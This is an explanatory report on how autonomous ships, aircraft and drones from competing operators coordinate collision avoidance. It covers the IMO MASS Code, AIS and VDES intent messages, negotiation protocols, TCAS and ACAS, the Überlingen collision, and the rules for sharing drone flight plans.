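Under a goal-based rule, the regulator sets the outcome and the company shows how its design will achieve it. The drafters wanted the Code to favor no particular technology and to avoid accidental barriers to new ones. Panos Stavrakakis co-chairs the group on autonomous ships at IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers and scientists. In the institute's article *MASS Code*, Stavrakakis argues that prescriptive rules can be a huge barrier to efficiency and safety, and expects goal-based rules to be friendlier to business.

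Another good reason not to fix a distance or time limit in 2026 is that few fully crewless ships are in service, so any limit would have been partly a guess. The amendments that Hannaford and colleagues asked deck officers about show how easily such a guess can be wrong.

But the argument works better for fires than for collisions. One of the Code's goals is that a fire confined to a compartment with no direct link to the ship's controls should not cause a loss of control. Two companies can achieve this in different ways without affecting each other. When two ships meet, the outcome depends on whether their methods are compatible, so letting each company choose its own method can undermine the goal for both. The Code could have stayed goal-based and still set goals for pairs of ships, such as a test in which two approved programs must pass each other safely.

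### What the critics said

According to IMO's record of the debate, delegations generally supported adopting the Code but had reservations. One state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability (which does not depend on fault) for more autonomous ships. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. The same state reserved the right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

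The Cook Islands objected that the draft did not adequately address the human element, and asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers who lose their jobs, particularly those from developing countries. Others warned that many developing countries lack the expertise and institutions to oversee these ships. One delegation thought there was too little experience to decide whether a remote operations centre could count as a location directly associated with the ship's bridge. The adopted text leaves that decision to each flag state.

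Some critics said the Code did not deal sufficiently with connectivity and network governance. They wanted an analysis of network capacity and an oversight mechanism like the one for the worldwide maritime distress system. This was the criticism closest to the problem of encounters between ships, but none of the recorded views concerned whether different companies' collision-avoidance programs would be compatible.

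Friedman comes closer to this when she objects that the Code generally considers risks to autonomous ships' systems and not risks that those systems cause. Her examples are ships that unintentionally gather information or interfere with a coastal state's communications. The adopted text partly supports her. Its general provision on risk assessment lists people on board, the environment and the safety of the autonomous ship, but not other ships, which appear only in the provisions on fallback states and collision avoidance.

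### The road to a mandatory code

IMO plans to use the voluntary years as an *experience-building phase*, in which governments and industry report how the Code works in practice. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the phase to produce data on implementation and analysis of where the Code needs changes or additions. The committee agreed to the phase in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework.

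Under the road map, IMO will start developing the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, together with a new chapter of SOLAS. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target, and accepted that it might have to revisit the adoption date. One view was that meeting the 2030 date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. Entry into force in 2036 seems more plausible, since the reporting system does not exist yet and six specialist sub-committees have to contribute.

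The next step is the committee's session of 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*, 2026), so there is no outcome to report as of early December. The working group's draft tasks for the session include a framework for the experience-building phase, a reporting template that specifies the data to collect, and a design for the repository that will hold the data.

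The template matters for encounters because there will be few relevant cases. The second stage of Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, one of the trials reported to the committee, involves four vessels and two operations centres. Stavrakakis expects adoption to be slow. Two autonomous ships from different companies may hardly ever meet before 2030, so most of the useful data will come from their encounters with crewed ships. To produce common statistics, reports would have to include when each ship acted, how close the ships passed and which rule each ship's crew or software judged to apply. Companies would also have to extract this information promptly, because they may delete the logs after 30 days.

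## How ships tell each other what they intend

The MASS Code does not set a common format for autonomous ships to announce turns to each other. Ships already broadcast their position and movement, and developers have tried several ways for them to share more. The table shows what the westbound cargo ship would learn from different messages about the northbound ship, which has to give way.

| Kind of message | What the northbound ship sends | What the westbound ship still doesn't know |
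|---|---|---|
| Position and course | Where it is, and that it is heading north at 12 knots | Whether it will turn |
| Planned route | The points it expects to pass, and when | Whether it will leave the route to avoid a collision |
| Proposed manoeuvre | An offer to turn 40 degrees to starboard if the westbound ship holds its course | What it will do if it gets no answer |
| Binding agreement | A promise to turn, in return for a promise to hold | Whether it will keep the promise |

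Planned routes and proposed manoeuvres are *intent messages*, which tell other agents what the sender plans to do next.

### Position and course

The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. Passenger ships must carry it, as must other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages. According to *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* (2025), a ship sends its position every two seconds to three minutes, depending on its speed and whether it is changing course, and the signal reaches other ships up to about 40 nautical miles away.

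A receiver can predict where the sender will be in ten minutes only by extending the sender's present course and assuming it won't turn. In the English Channel collision that Porathe describes, the pilot could see the ferry on radar but guessed its route wrongly, so more frequent reports would not have helped.

AIS data can also be false. The *Definition study on Intention sharing* (2024), a design for route messages commissioned by the Dutch waterways agency Rijkswaterstaat, calls AIS's lack of authentication a well-known problem. A receiver cannot check who sent a message, so an attacker can *spoof* AIS messages by transmitting under another ship's identity. The problem is common enough that the European Maritime Safety Agency has a procedure for reporting it, set out in its *SafeSeaNet Incident Report Guidelines* (2025).

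A small error in a ship's reported position can make a close pass look safe. If a false AIS message put the westbound cargo ship 0.8 miles east of its true position, the northbound ship's software would calculate a closest point of approach (CPA) of 1.27 miles. That is above the company's one-mile limit, so the software would do nothing, although the ships were due to pass 0.71 miles apart. A program that compared AIS with the ship's own radar should detect the mismatch.

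### VDES and signed messages

The planned successor to AIS is the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), which includes AIS and adds more radio channels, with satellite links for remote waters. The longest route message in the Dutch design takes up two AIS slots. One VDES slot can carry up to 5,488 bits, about eleven times the size of that message.

IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026) amends SOLAS so that a ship may carry either AIS or VDES. The change takes effect on 1 January 2028 unless enough governments object by the middle of 2027. Either system must automatically send the ship's identity, position, course, speed and similar information. The amendment does not require ships to send a planned route. Because ships can keep AIS, a ship with VDES will still meet many ships that cannot receive its extra messages.

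Authentication is not yet an established part of VDES, although some descriptions present it as one. The *Report on the Seminar on VDES* (2025) from IALA, the international body for navigation aids, lists authentication as something VDES *can* provide, with guidelines still to come. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* stated in March 2025 that nobody had yet settled on a system for authenticating messages between users.

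It proposes digital signatures where there is enough radio capacity. The sender adds a code that only its private key can produce, and receivers check it with the matching public key. For busy waters it suggests a method that uses less data, but only for messages from shore stations to ships. Ships in a crowded strait, where a false message could do the most harm, would still need a way to check each other's messages.

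### Sharing a planned route

IMO's draft guidance on route exchange, which comes up for approval in December 2026, would not require ships to share their routes. The sub-committee that finished the draft in June also listed proposals for possible later changes to other IMO instruments, according to *IMO Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications and Search and Rescue (NCSR)* (2026), a summary by the Indian Register of Shipping (IRClass).

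Dutch inland shipping has a more detailed design. Many Dutch barges have a *track pilot*, which steers along a digital route while the skipper supervises, so the planned route already exists as data. In this design, the ship broadcasts a series of points covering up to the next ten minutes, each with a heading and an arrival time. A receiver that draws straight lines between the points should always get the ship's planned position right to within five metres.

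The ship repeats the message at least once a minute and sends a new one immediately if the plan changes. Receivers discard a plan that is two minutes old. The ship can also cancel a plan without replacing it by sending a separate message. Each plan has a reliability label, which is "very high" only if the track pilot is following the route and controls both rudder and throttle, and "low" if the skipper is steering by hand along a projected shipping lane.

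Before this design, Rijkswaterstaat (2022) published a simulator study by the Dutch maritime institute MARIN. Six skippers, each with more than 15 years' experience, sailed simulated barges on the river Waal and in Rotterdam, using track pilots from three suppliers. Two groups of three skippers each sailed eight scenarios, for a total of 16 runs, some with shared routes on the screen and some without.

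With shared routes, the skippers reacted earlier to developing encounters and used the radio less. They rated the routes' usefulness at 5.7 out of 7 on average. The rating was 7 in fog but 4 in heavy traffic, where overlapping lines cluttered the screen.

Sharing routes also created new problems. Some skippers sent their route and waited for the other ship to adapt to it. When both did so, neither gave way, which is the worst outcome in the crossing game. Others changed their route shortly before meeting another ship, too late to help much. The researchers also suspected that skippers felt safer with shared routes and so were more willing to break priority rules. Sometimes the track pilot strayed from the route it was broadcasting, and the skipper noticed late.

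Six people are too few to show whether shared routes make traffic safer overall, and the skippers had only a few hours' training on unfinished displays. But the waiting problem also comes from the broadcast itself, which shows what each ship plans to do but not which one should change its plan if their routes conflict. The study therefore recommended clear procedures for how ships settle their routes. The later Dutch design improved the message but did not include a reply, and it comes with a warning that a sender should never assume anyone has received the message.

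### From announcement to negotiation

Suppose the two cargo ships have kept their course and speed until twelve minutes before the closest approach. The northbound ship announces that it will halve its speed in two minutes. The westbound ship can calculate that the northbound ship would then lose its lead and they would pass only 0.22 miles apart. They would pass 1.7 miles apart if the westbound ship halved its speed immediately instead and the northbound ship carried on. To arrange that, the ships need a way to make and accept proposals.

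Tran, Lauvås and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Distributed Collision Avoidance With Intention Consensus for Inland Autonomous Ships*, developed a method for this with no central controller. Each ship works out a plan for *every* ship in the encounter, itself included. The ships then exchange plans and revise them in rounds:

1. Each ship takes the average of the latest plans it has from all the ships.
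2. It calculates a new plan that scores well by its own measure, with a penalty for differing from the average.
3. It sends out the new plan, along with a correction that builds up for as long as its plans keep differing from the average.

The score adds up the risk of collision, the cost of manoeuvring and a term for traffic rules, such as a preference for turning to starboard when meeting head-on. A lower score is better. For two ships that will be a distance x apart along the route and y across it, k time steps from now, the risk is

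R = K / √(1 + ck) × exp(−x²/a) × exp(−y²/b)

K sets how heavily the risk counts, c reduces the weight of risks further in the future, and a and b set the size and shape of the zone to keep clear. The risk is close to zero when the ships are far apart and rises steeply as they approach.

The method applies a penalty for asking another ship to move, and the penalty depends on right of way. If the other ship must give way, the method multiplies the penalty by 0.12, which makes the request more likely. If neither ship has priority, the multiplier is 1. If the ship doing the calculation must give way, the multiplier is so large that it will always choose to move itself. In the running example, both ships' plans would therefore have the northbound ship turn. A ship may never propose that another turn to port.

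The ships stop after a fixed maximum number of rounds. Tran and colleagues set the maximum at two because five rounds gave no improvement in simulation and ten slightly reduced the safety margins. They also prove that the plans converge if the rounds continue, every ship keeps taking part, and delays stay within a limit. After two rounds the plans may not have converged, so the evidence that the method is safe comes mainly from the tests.

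### Late and lost messages

Tran and colleagues wrote two versions of the method. In the synchronous one, every ship waits for all the others before starting the next round, so one late message can double the time a round takes. In the asynchronous one, each ship carries on with the latest plan it has from each of the others.

Both the synchronous and asynchronous versions resolved simulated crossings of four and six ships without significant collision risk, but they did not always assign the same roles. In the six-ship crossing, ships 1 and 4 each had priority over other ships, but neither had priority over the other. Ship 1 gave way in the synchronous version and ship 4 in the asynchronous one, because the timing of the messages broke the tie. A fixed tie-break rule, such as comparing identity numbers, would be easier to predict and to check afterwards.

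Tran and colleagues then set a 5% chance that each update in the six-ship crossing would not reach the other ships. The ships took longer to calculate their plans and kept smaller safety margins. If a ship loses contact altogether, its software can still avoid collisions without shared plans, as an ordinary avoidance program does.

The field trials used three uncrewed boats, each two metres long, in the harbour at Trondheim in Norway. The boats communicated over a 4G mobile network and updated their plans every five seconds. Tran and colleagues counted any distance of at least four metres as safe. When the rules put all three boats in a clear order, the two on crossing courses came no closer than about 15 metres. When those two both had the right to stand on and had to negotiate, they came within about 10 metres, because negotiating took longer and the boats turned later.

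In another trial, strong wind pushed a stand-on boat off the path it had sent to the other boat, and the other boat made a larger turn to compensate. Tran and colleagues suggest that, in the last round, the sender replace its ideal path with a forecast that better accounts for how the boat moves.

These trials are good evidence that the method can run on small computers outdoors, but weaker evidence that it would work for ships in mid-ocean, where there is no 4G network and a loaded ship takes far longer to turn than a two-metre boat. All the boats also ran the same software, and no people were steering.

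### Bargaining with a crewed ship

A person on a conventional ship cannot send a mathematical plan for every ship nearby several times a minute. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a negotiation method in which the autonomous ship does most of the calculation and the conventional ship's crew has little to do. The two ships bargain using the *Zeuthen strategy*, a rule from economics for deciding who should make the next concession.

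In the usual form of the concession rule, each side takes what it would lose by accepting the other's offer and divides that by what it would lose if the talks failed. The side with the smaller result concedes. Suppose a northbound and a westbound cargo ship each ask the other to turn. A collision would cost either owner 100, while a detour would cost the northbound ship's owner 1 and the westbound ship's owner 4. The results are 1/100 and 4/100, so the northbound ship, whose detour is cheaper, concedes and turns.

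At the start, the autonomous ship does not know how burdensome a manoeuvre would be for the crewed ship. In Wang and colleagues' method, it estimates such information by Bayesian learning, starting with a guess and revising it as new evidence arrives. In their simulations, negotiation resolved encounters in which the ships had previously failed to coordinate, and spared the autonomous ship some unnecessary manoeuvres. Simulations cannot establish whether a busy officer on watch would answer in time or agree to bargain at all.

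### Radio agreements that contradict the rules

Navigators can already negotiate by voice radio. Critics have long objected that these agreements have contributed to collisions, particularly when they contradict the COLREGs. The officers may misunderstand each other, or one may be talking to the wrong ship.

Suppose the westbound cargo ship's operator arranges by radio to slow to 6 knots and let "the ship on my port bow" pass ahead. If the northbound ship keeps its speed, the two will pass 3.13 miles apart. But if a third ship answered the call, the northbound ship has no information about the arrangement and still has to give way. If it also slows to 6 knots, it and the cargo ship will pass 0.71 miles apart, the same distance as if no call had been made.

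Even overheard messages can mislead, as when the master of Alexandra 1 mistook instructions to a tug for instructions to Ever Smart.

Digital messages deal with part of this objection because they can include the sender's and receiver's identity numbers, use fixed terms instead of accented English, and give a turn in degrees and a time in seconds. But even with clear messages, two ships can agree to something that contradicts the rules, while other ships nearby will expect both to follow them.

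### False announcements

Sending an announcement takes almost no effort, so a ship can lie. In the bargaining example, the northbound ship could claim that a detour would cost its owner 5 instead of 1. The results would then be 5/100 and 4/100, and the westbound ship would concede. The northbound ship's owner would save 1 and the other owner would lose 4. A digital signature would not prevent this, because it proves only who sent the message.

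How serious a false message is depends on what it is about. If a ship promises to turn at a certain time and does not, the other ship can see this on radar and still act, provided the promised time was early enough. A ship's costs and handling are much harder to check, and in Tran and colleagues' method each ship learns how the others handle from their messages. A protocol for rival owners should therefore rely as far as possible on what both sides can observe, as a right-of-way rule does, even if that sometimes sends the wrong ship on the longer detour.

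A ship can also leave a route that it agreed to in good faith. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nash bargaining strategy in autonomous decision making for multi-ship collision avoidance*, had simulated ships exchange routes until they reached a solution that no ship could improve on without making another worse off. They report that this took a limited number of rounds when all the ships complied with their new routes. Ships with rival owners may not always comply, and those that do will have planned around routes that the others are no longer following.

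### Messages that do not connect

AIS already has an international message for broadcasting a route, and the Danish Maritime Authority has its own version, which defines the timestamp differently. Neither can give an arrival time for each point on the route, so the Dutch designers defined a third format. They involved almost all the suppliers of track pilots and electronic charts for inland shipping, which improves the format's chances of adoption.

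Suppliers who follow the same document can still build incompatible products. According to its text, the Dutch route message can hold nine points, but the field that counts them is three bits long and cannot go above seven. The table that defines the message gives the length of each additional point as 53 bits, but the parts listed add up to 43. If one supplier used 53 and another 43, the receiver would misread everything after the second point. Suppliers would probably find this in their first joint test, provided someone organises one.

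Ships that understand each other's messages must also agree on how to respond. *A Decentralized Negotiation Protocol for Collaborative Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Akdağ, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol for ships whose avoidance programs differ. Each ship keeps its own program but follows common rules for making concessions, moving between selfish and generous choices during the negotiation. The researchers tested it with two different programs, in simulation and on the water. This approach suits rival companies better than requiring identical software, though two programs from one research project are an easier test than products from companies that have never worked together.

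### When no answer comes

Ships will still need a rule even with better radios, because no number of confirmations makes an agreement certain if any message can be lost. Suppose the westbound ship offers to slow down and the northbound ship accepts. The northbound ship cannot be sure that its acceptance arrived, so it needs a confirmation. The westbound ship then cannot be sure that its confirmation arrived, and so on. Computer scientists call this the *two generals problem*, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture.

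The effect of a lost message depends on whether the agreement follows the COLREGs or reverses the roles they assign. The westbound ship's offer to slow down reverses them. If the northbound ship's acceptance is lost, the northbound ship keeps its course and speed, believing they have a deal. The westbound ship has heard nothing, so it also keeps its course and speed, as a stand-on ship should. They then pass 0.71 miles apart unless one of them notices in time.

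Suppose instead that, earlier in the encounter, the northbound ship had announced a 40-degree turn to starboard and asked the westbound ship to hold its course. If the message is lost, the northbound ship still turns and the westbound ship still holds its course. They pass 1.03 miles apart, just as they would have if the message had arrived.

A protocol could therefore let ships freely agree on details the rules leave open, such as when the give-way ship will turn and how far. It should make role reversals harder, for example by requiring the give-way ship to keep clear until its radar shows that the other ship has begun the agreed manoeuvre. That would rule out some efficient last-minute deals, including the one that would have left 1.7 miles between the cargo ships. But if a message were lost, both ships would keep the roles they had before they exchanged messages, which are also the roles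 the crew of a fishing boat with no digital link would expect.

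## How aircraft and drones coordinate machine to machine

Unlike autonomous ships, large aircraft already have a standard message for telling each other which way they will move, and a rule for when two aircraft choose at the same time. They use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose current form is TCAS II. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when a controller or a pilot has made a mistake. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

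### From interrogation to instruction

Suppose airliners from two rival companies are flying straight toward each other at 36,000 feet, each at 450 knots. Each has a transponder, a radio that answers radar signals and broadcasts the aircraft's 24-bit address once a second. Each aircraft's collision avoidance system, TCAS, picks up the other's address and sends an interrogation to it. TCAS calculates the distance from the time the reply takes, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS can measure direction only roughly, so it instructs pilots to climb or descend but never to turn.

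It estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance r by the closing speed c, as if the aircraft were on a collision course, because it lacks the accurate directions needed for the calculation the two cargo ships used. The airliners approach each other at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so at 8.75 nautical miles they are 35 seconds apart.

Simple division works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 36 knots, 35 seconds is only 0.35 miles, and a small turn at that range could cause a collision almost without warning. TCAS therefore uses a modified time,

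(r − D²/r) / c

where D is a safety distance that depends on altitude. With D at 1.1 miles, its value for this height, the slow overtaking reaches the 35-second limit at 1.29 miles instead of 0.35. The head-on case hardly changes, from 8.75 miles to 8.89.

At this height, the system issues a *traffic advisory* when the modified time falls to 48 seconds (with a slightly larger D). Pilots hear "Traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft, but must not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, the system issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilots about their vertical speed. For either alert, the aircraft must also be close in altitude or about to be.

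To choose between up and down, TCAS predicts where its own aircraft would be at the closest approach if the pilots took five seconds to react and then climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft starting from level flight would move about 710 feet this way in 35 seconds. TCAS normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can still get a sufficient gap, which is 600 feet at this height. It then orders the mildest manoeuvre that achieves this gap. In a year of European radar data, 64% of first instructions were to level off.

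### One message and one tie-break

Once TCAS has chosen a direction, it sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same choice. If the first aircraft is going to climb, the message means "do not pass above". The other aircraft's TCAS checks for such a message before it chooses, and takes the remaining direction. EUROCONTROL warns that the term "coordination" may mislead, because the two systems do not negotiate.

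The receiver sends no acknowledgement. The sender repeats the message at least once a second for as long as the threat lasts. A single lost message usually causes a delay of only a second, although repetition doesn't solve the two generals problem.

One aircraft normally detects the threat slightly before the other, but if both choose a direction at the same instant, they may both choose to climb. The aircraft with the lower 24-bit address then keeps its choice and the one with the higher address reverses, which can happen on the next one-second cycle. This tie-break doesn't require judging which aircraft is more agile or more at fault, but it works only if every address is unique. EUROCONTROL mentions rare reports of transponders with the wrong address, and TCAS ignores any aircraft with the same address as its own.

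When several aircraft are in conflict, TCAS coordinates with each of the others separately, and it can order its pilots to pass above one and below another. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided head-on over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft had TCAS, but it did not prevent the collision because the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing.

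### A table in place of fixed thresholds

TCAS often gives instructions when there is no real danger, for example to an aircraft that is climbing fast but about to level off. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces TCAS's fixed thresholds with a table of numbers that engineers compute in advance. The version for large aircraft is ACAS Xa.

The engineers assign a high cost to a collision and small costs to disruptions, such as giving an instruction or reversing one. A computer then works out the expected cost of every action in every situation. For a situation s and an action a, the standard form of the calculation is

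Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) × min Q(s′,a′)

C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ follows a moment later, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available then. The calculation starts at the closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. For example, if a collision has a cost of 10,000 and an instruction has a cost of 10, an instruction is worth giving only if it cuts the chance of collision by more than 0.1 percentage points.

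In flight, ACAS Xa estimates the probable positions and speeds of both aircraft about once a second, looks up a score for each possible action and chooses the best one, which is usually to do nothing. Although it uses probabilities, the same inputs always produce the same instruction.

A European study simulated 12 million flight hours, in which ACAS Xa gave 638 instructions and TCAS gave 1,624. TCAS reduced the risk of collision to 4.9% of what it would be without a collision avoidance system, and ACAS Xa reduced it to between 3.7% and 4.2%. TCAS still did better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had such a system. These figures come from models, not real accidents, which are too rare to compare.

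ACAS Xa sends the same kind of message as TCAS and normally follows the same address rule, so the two can work together although they reach their decisions in different ways. A TCAS aircraft needs to receive the other aircraft's choice of up or down, but not the reasons for it. Their compatibility is a strong argument against requiring every ship to use the same algorithm. The two avoidance programs in the Lighthouse simulations had no such message. A ship's choice would be harder to put in a message than up or down, because a ship can turn by any angle, change speed or do both.

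The European Union approved ACAS Xa for use from March 2025, but EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft would fly with it there.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying west and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying north were on course to collide at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, was controlling both aircraft, and its controller in Zurich was working at two screens. His telephones were out of order and he did not know that his warning system was off, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a site for pilots.

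The times below follow the account of Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb; crew descends | TCAS orders a descent; crew descends |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order; crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
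| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |

One member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know that TCAS had given either crew an instruction. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) records that all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

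TCAS had correctly told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller's order would also have worked by itself, since he had told only the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing would have stayed level. The aircraft would even have moved apart if the Tupolev had climbed and the Boeing had stayed level. The only dangerous combination was the one that happened, in which both aircraft descended because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS.

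TCAS version 7.0 could reverse its instructions if the first ones were not working, but it failed to do so when two aircraft were both climbing or both descending while staying within 100 feet of each other in height. Eight similar cases occurred in European airspace in the five years after this accident. Version 7.1 detects this situation and reverses the instruction to the aircraft that is obeying. It can do this once ten seconds have passed since the first instruction, provided at least four seconds remain before a possible collision. Judging by those time limits alone, it could have told the Boeing to climb at any time between 26 and 4 seconds before the collision.

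### Which instruction takes precedence

The crews ranked their instructions differently because the rules allowed it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the international procedures ambiguous, so national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an addition. Skyguide, which the investigators criticised most widely, accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

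They also concluded, in a passage of their report quoted by FlightGlobal, that the design of TCAS allows no procedure after a resolution advisory other than following it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, changed its procedures accordingly. Pilots must now follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. If a controller contradicts it, the pilots reply "Unable, TCAS RA". Once the pilots have reported the advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path.

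At Überlingen, it was more important that both crews rank TCAS and the controller in the same order than which one they ranked first. But there are good reasons to put TCAS first in the last half-minute before a possible collision. It updates every second, while ground radar takes 4 to 10 seconds. It also gives the two aircraft compatible instructions, which a controller may not know about until a pilot has time to report them.

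Autonomous ships could repeat the same mistake. Under the MASS Code, a ship's master should be able to override its software immediately. If the software has already sent another ship a commitment to turn, an override may leave that ship relying on a turn that doesn't happen. Both ships therefore have to use the same order of precedence, and the override has to trigger its own message to the other ship.

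Ranking warnings also causes a problem when a higher-ranked one is false. Warnings about stalling, wind shear and the ground rank above TCAS. EUROCONTROL explains that interference with satellite navigation can trigger a false ground warning even at cruising altitude. TCAS then withdraws any instruction it has given and gives no new ones until ten seconds after the warning ends.

Pilots do not always follow clear rules either. In the European radar data, eight seconds after a first instruction, pilots had followed it correctly in only 55% of cases. In the rest, they responded too weakly, too strongly, in the wrong direction or not at all. A pilot who ignores TCAS can leave the other aircraft worse off than if his own had no TCAS, because his equipment has already sent a signal that rules out one direction for the other aircraft.

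### Why airlines cooperate

Four American manufacturers sell TCAS, but all four products use the same logic for avoiding collisions and coordinating with other aircraft, so rival airlines don't each have their own version. Every product must meet a common technical standard before it can be certified, a step that the MASS Code leaves out.

Carrying the equipment is also compulsory. An EU regulation (2025) requires either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on turbine aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers. In the United States, TCAS has been mandatory on turbine aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats since 1994, according to slides by the aviation regulator, the FAA.

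Airlines also have an incentive to fit TCAS and follow its instructions. Fitting it cuts an aircraft's own risk of collision by a factor of more than three, regardless of how many others have it, whereas a convention is useful only if others follow it. In the European data, there was one instruction for every 7,250 flight hours, and it lasted 25 seconds on average, so an airline would save very little by ignoring instructions and leaving the other aircraft to move out of the way.

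Small drones have none of these advantages yet. The EU's equipment rule exempts unmanned aircraft, and TCAS can't detect a small drone without a transponder. ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X for small drones, can steer around aircraft that it detects but doesn't coordinate with TCAS. It could coordinate with other small drones, but only over a direct radio link that was not available in April 2025. ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, does coordinate with TCAS. It can order turns as well as climbs, and may carry out its instructions without waiting for a pilot. Some manufacturers sell their own avoidance systems, but EUROCONTROL warns that the manoeuvres these systems make may not be compatible with those of TCAS or ACAS X.

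### Sharing flight plans before take-off

Competing drone companies do most of their coordination before take-off. Each company uses a traffic service, either its own or a contractor's, to compare its planned flights with everyone else's. The main standard for this is ASTM F3548, which ASTM International first published in 2021. It describes a flight as an *operational intent*, one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. *New FAA Regulations*, a guide from the training company Drone U, defines strategic conflict detection as resolving overlaps between these blocks before they lead to a collision.

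Suppose one company has planned a delivery across a park at noon, and a rival wants to cross the same park. The rival's service goes through these steps:

1. It asks a shared directory which other services have plans near its route at that time.
2. It gets the details of those plans directly from the services concerned.
3. It looks for blocks that overlap in both space and time, and changes its own route, height or departure time if it finds any.
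4. It registers its plan in the directory, and includes a code for the latest version of every nearby plan.
5. During the flight, it tells the other services if the drone leaves its blocks.

The codes prevent miscoordination that checking alone would miss. If two services check the same empty block at the same moment, both will find it free. The first to register succeeds. The directory rejects the second because that service's list lacks the code of the plan just registered, and the service has to check again. Order of arrival breaks the tie, as the 24-bit address does in TCAS. The directory doesn't hold the routes themselves, so a company doesn't have to reveal its whole day's business to its competitors.

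Each plan also has a priority level. A police or ambulance drone with higher priority can take a block that another drone has already reserved, and the other drone's company must change its plan. If two plans have equal priority, the earlier one normally stands unless the regulator permits overlaps.

This arrangement is less demanding than TCAS because nobody has to decide anything in 35 seconds. But it works only for drones whose services take part and while they stay near their planned routes. A gust or a battery fault can take a drone out of its block, and other drones then need a way to detect and avoid it.

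In July 2024 the FAA allowed two competing delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly drones beyond their pilots' sight in shared airspace near Dallas, using traffic services to keep the drones apart. The approval is good evidence that rivals can connect their systems and satisfy a regulator, but it doesn't show how safe the method is. Measuring safety would require counts of overlapping plans, departures from reserved blocks and close passes. To judge fairness, a regulator would also need to know whose flights were delayed.

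The proposed US rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, would require companies that provide drone coordination services to get FAA certification, FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports. That would give drones something like the common certification that airliners have.

### Drones and crewed aircraft

Under Part 107, the existing US rules for small drones, a drone must give way to all other aircraft. Part 108 would partly reverse this. As the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains, a drone operating under Part 108 would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft except in four cases:

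- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, either through the standard system, ADS-B, or through an approved alternative.
- The encounter is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The drone is over an area in the highest category of population density.

The rule would give pilots a reason to broadcast their positions, and drones can easily avoid aircraft that do. But a good rule must depend on something both sides can observe. The pilot of an aircraft that isn't broadcasting would have to spot a small drone in time to give way to it, which is much harder than seeing another aeroplane.

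A transmitter that fails without warning could be worse. If a helicopter's ADS-B failed this way, its pilot would still expect drones to keep clear. A nearby drone would receive no signal, and outside the busy airspace and dense areas listed above, the proposal would not require it to detect silent aircraft by other means. Both would continue on course, which is the worst outcome in the crossing game. The FAA seems to have seen this problem, since it asked whether devices can alert users when they stop working.

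More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Critics said rules that vary by area would cause confusion, and many doubted that crewed aircraft could give way to drones in practice. Some wanted every crewed aircraft at low altitude to broadcast its position. Others thought drone companies, as the newcomers, should pay for sensors instead. Cheap portable transmitters would ease this dispute over costs.

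The FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days in January 2026 to ask about broadcasting devices. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was due by 7 December 2026 but was still under government review on 3 December. Ryan also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

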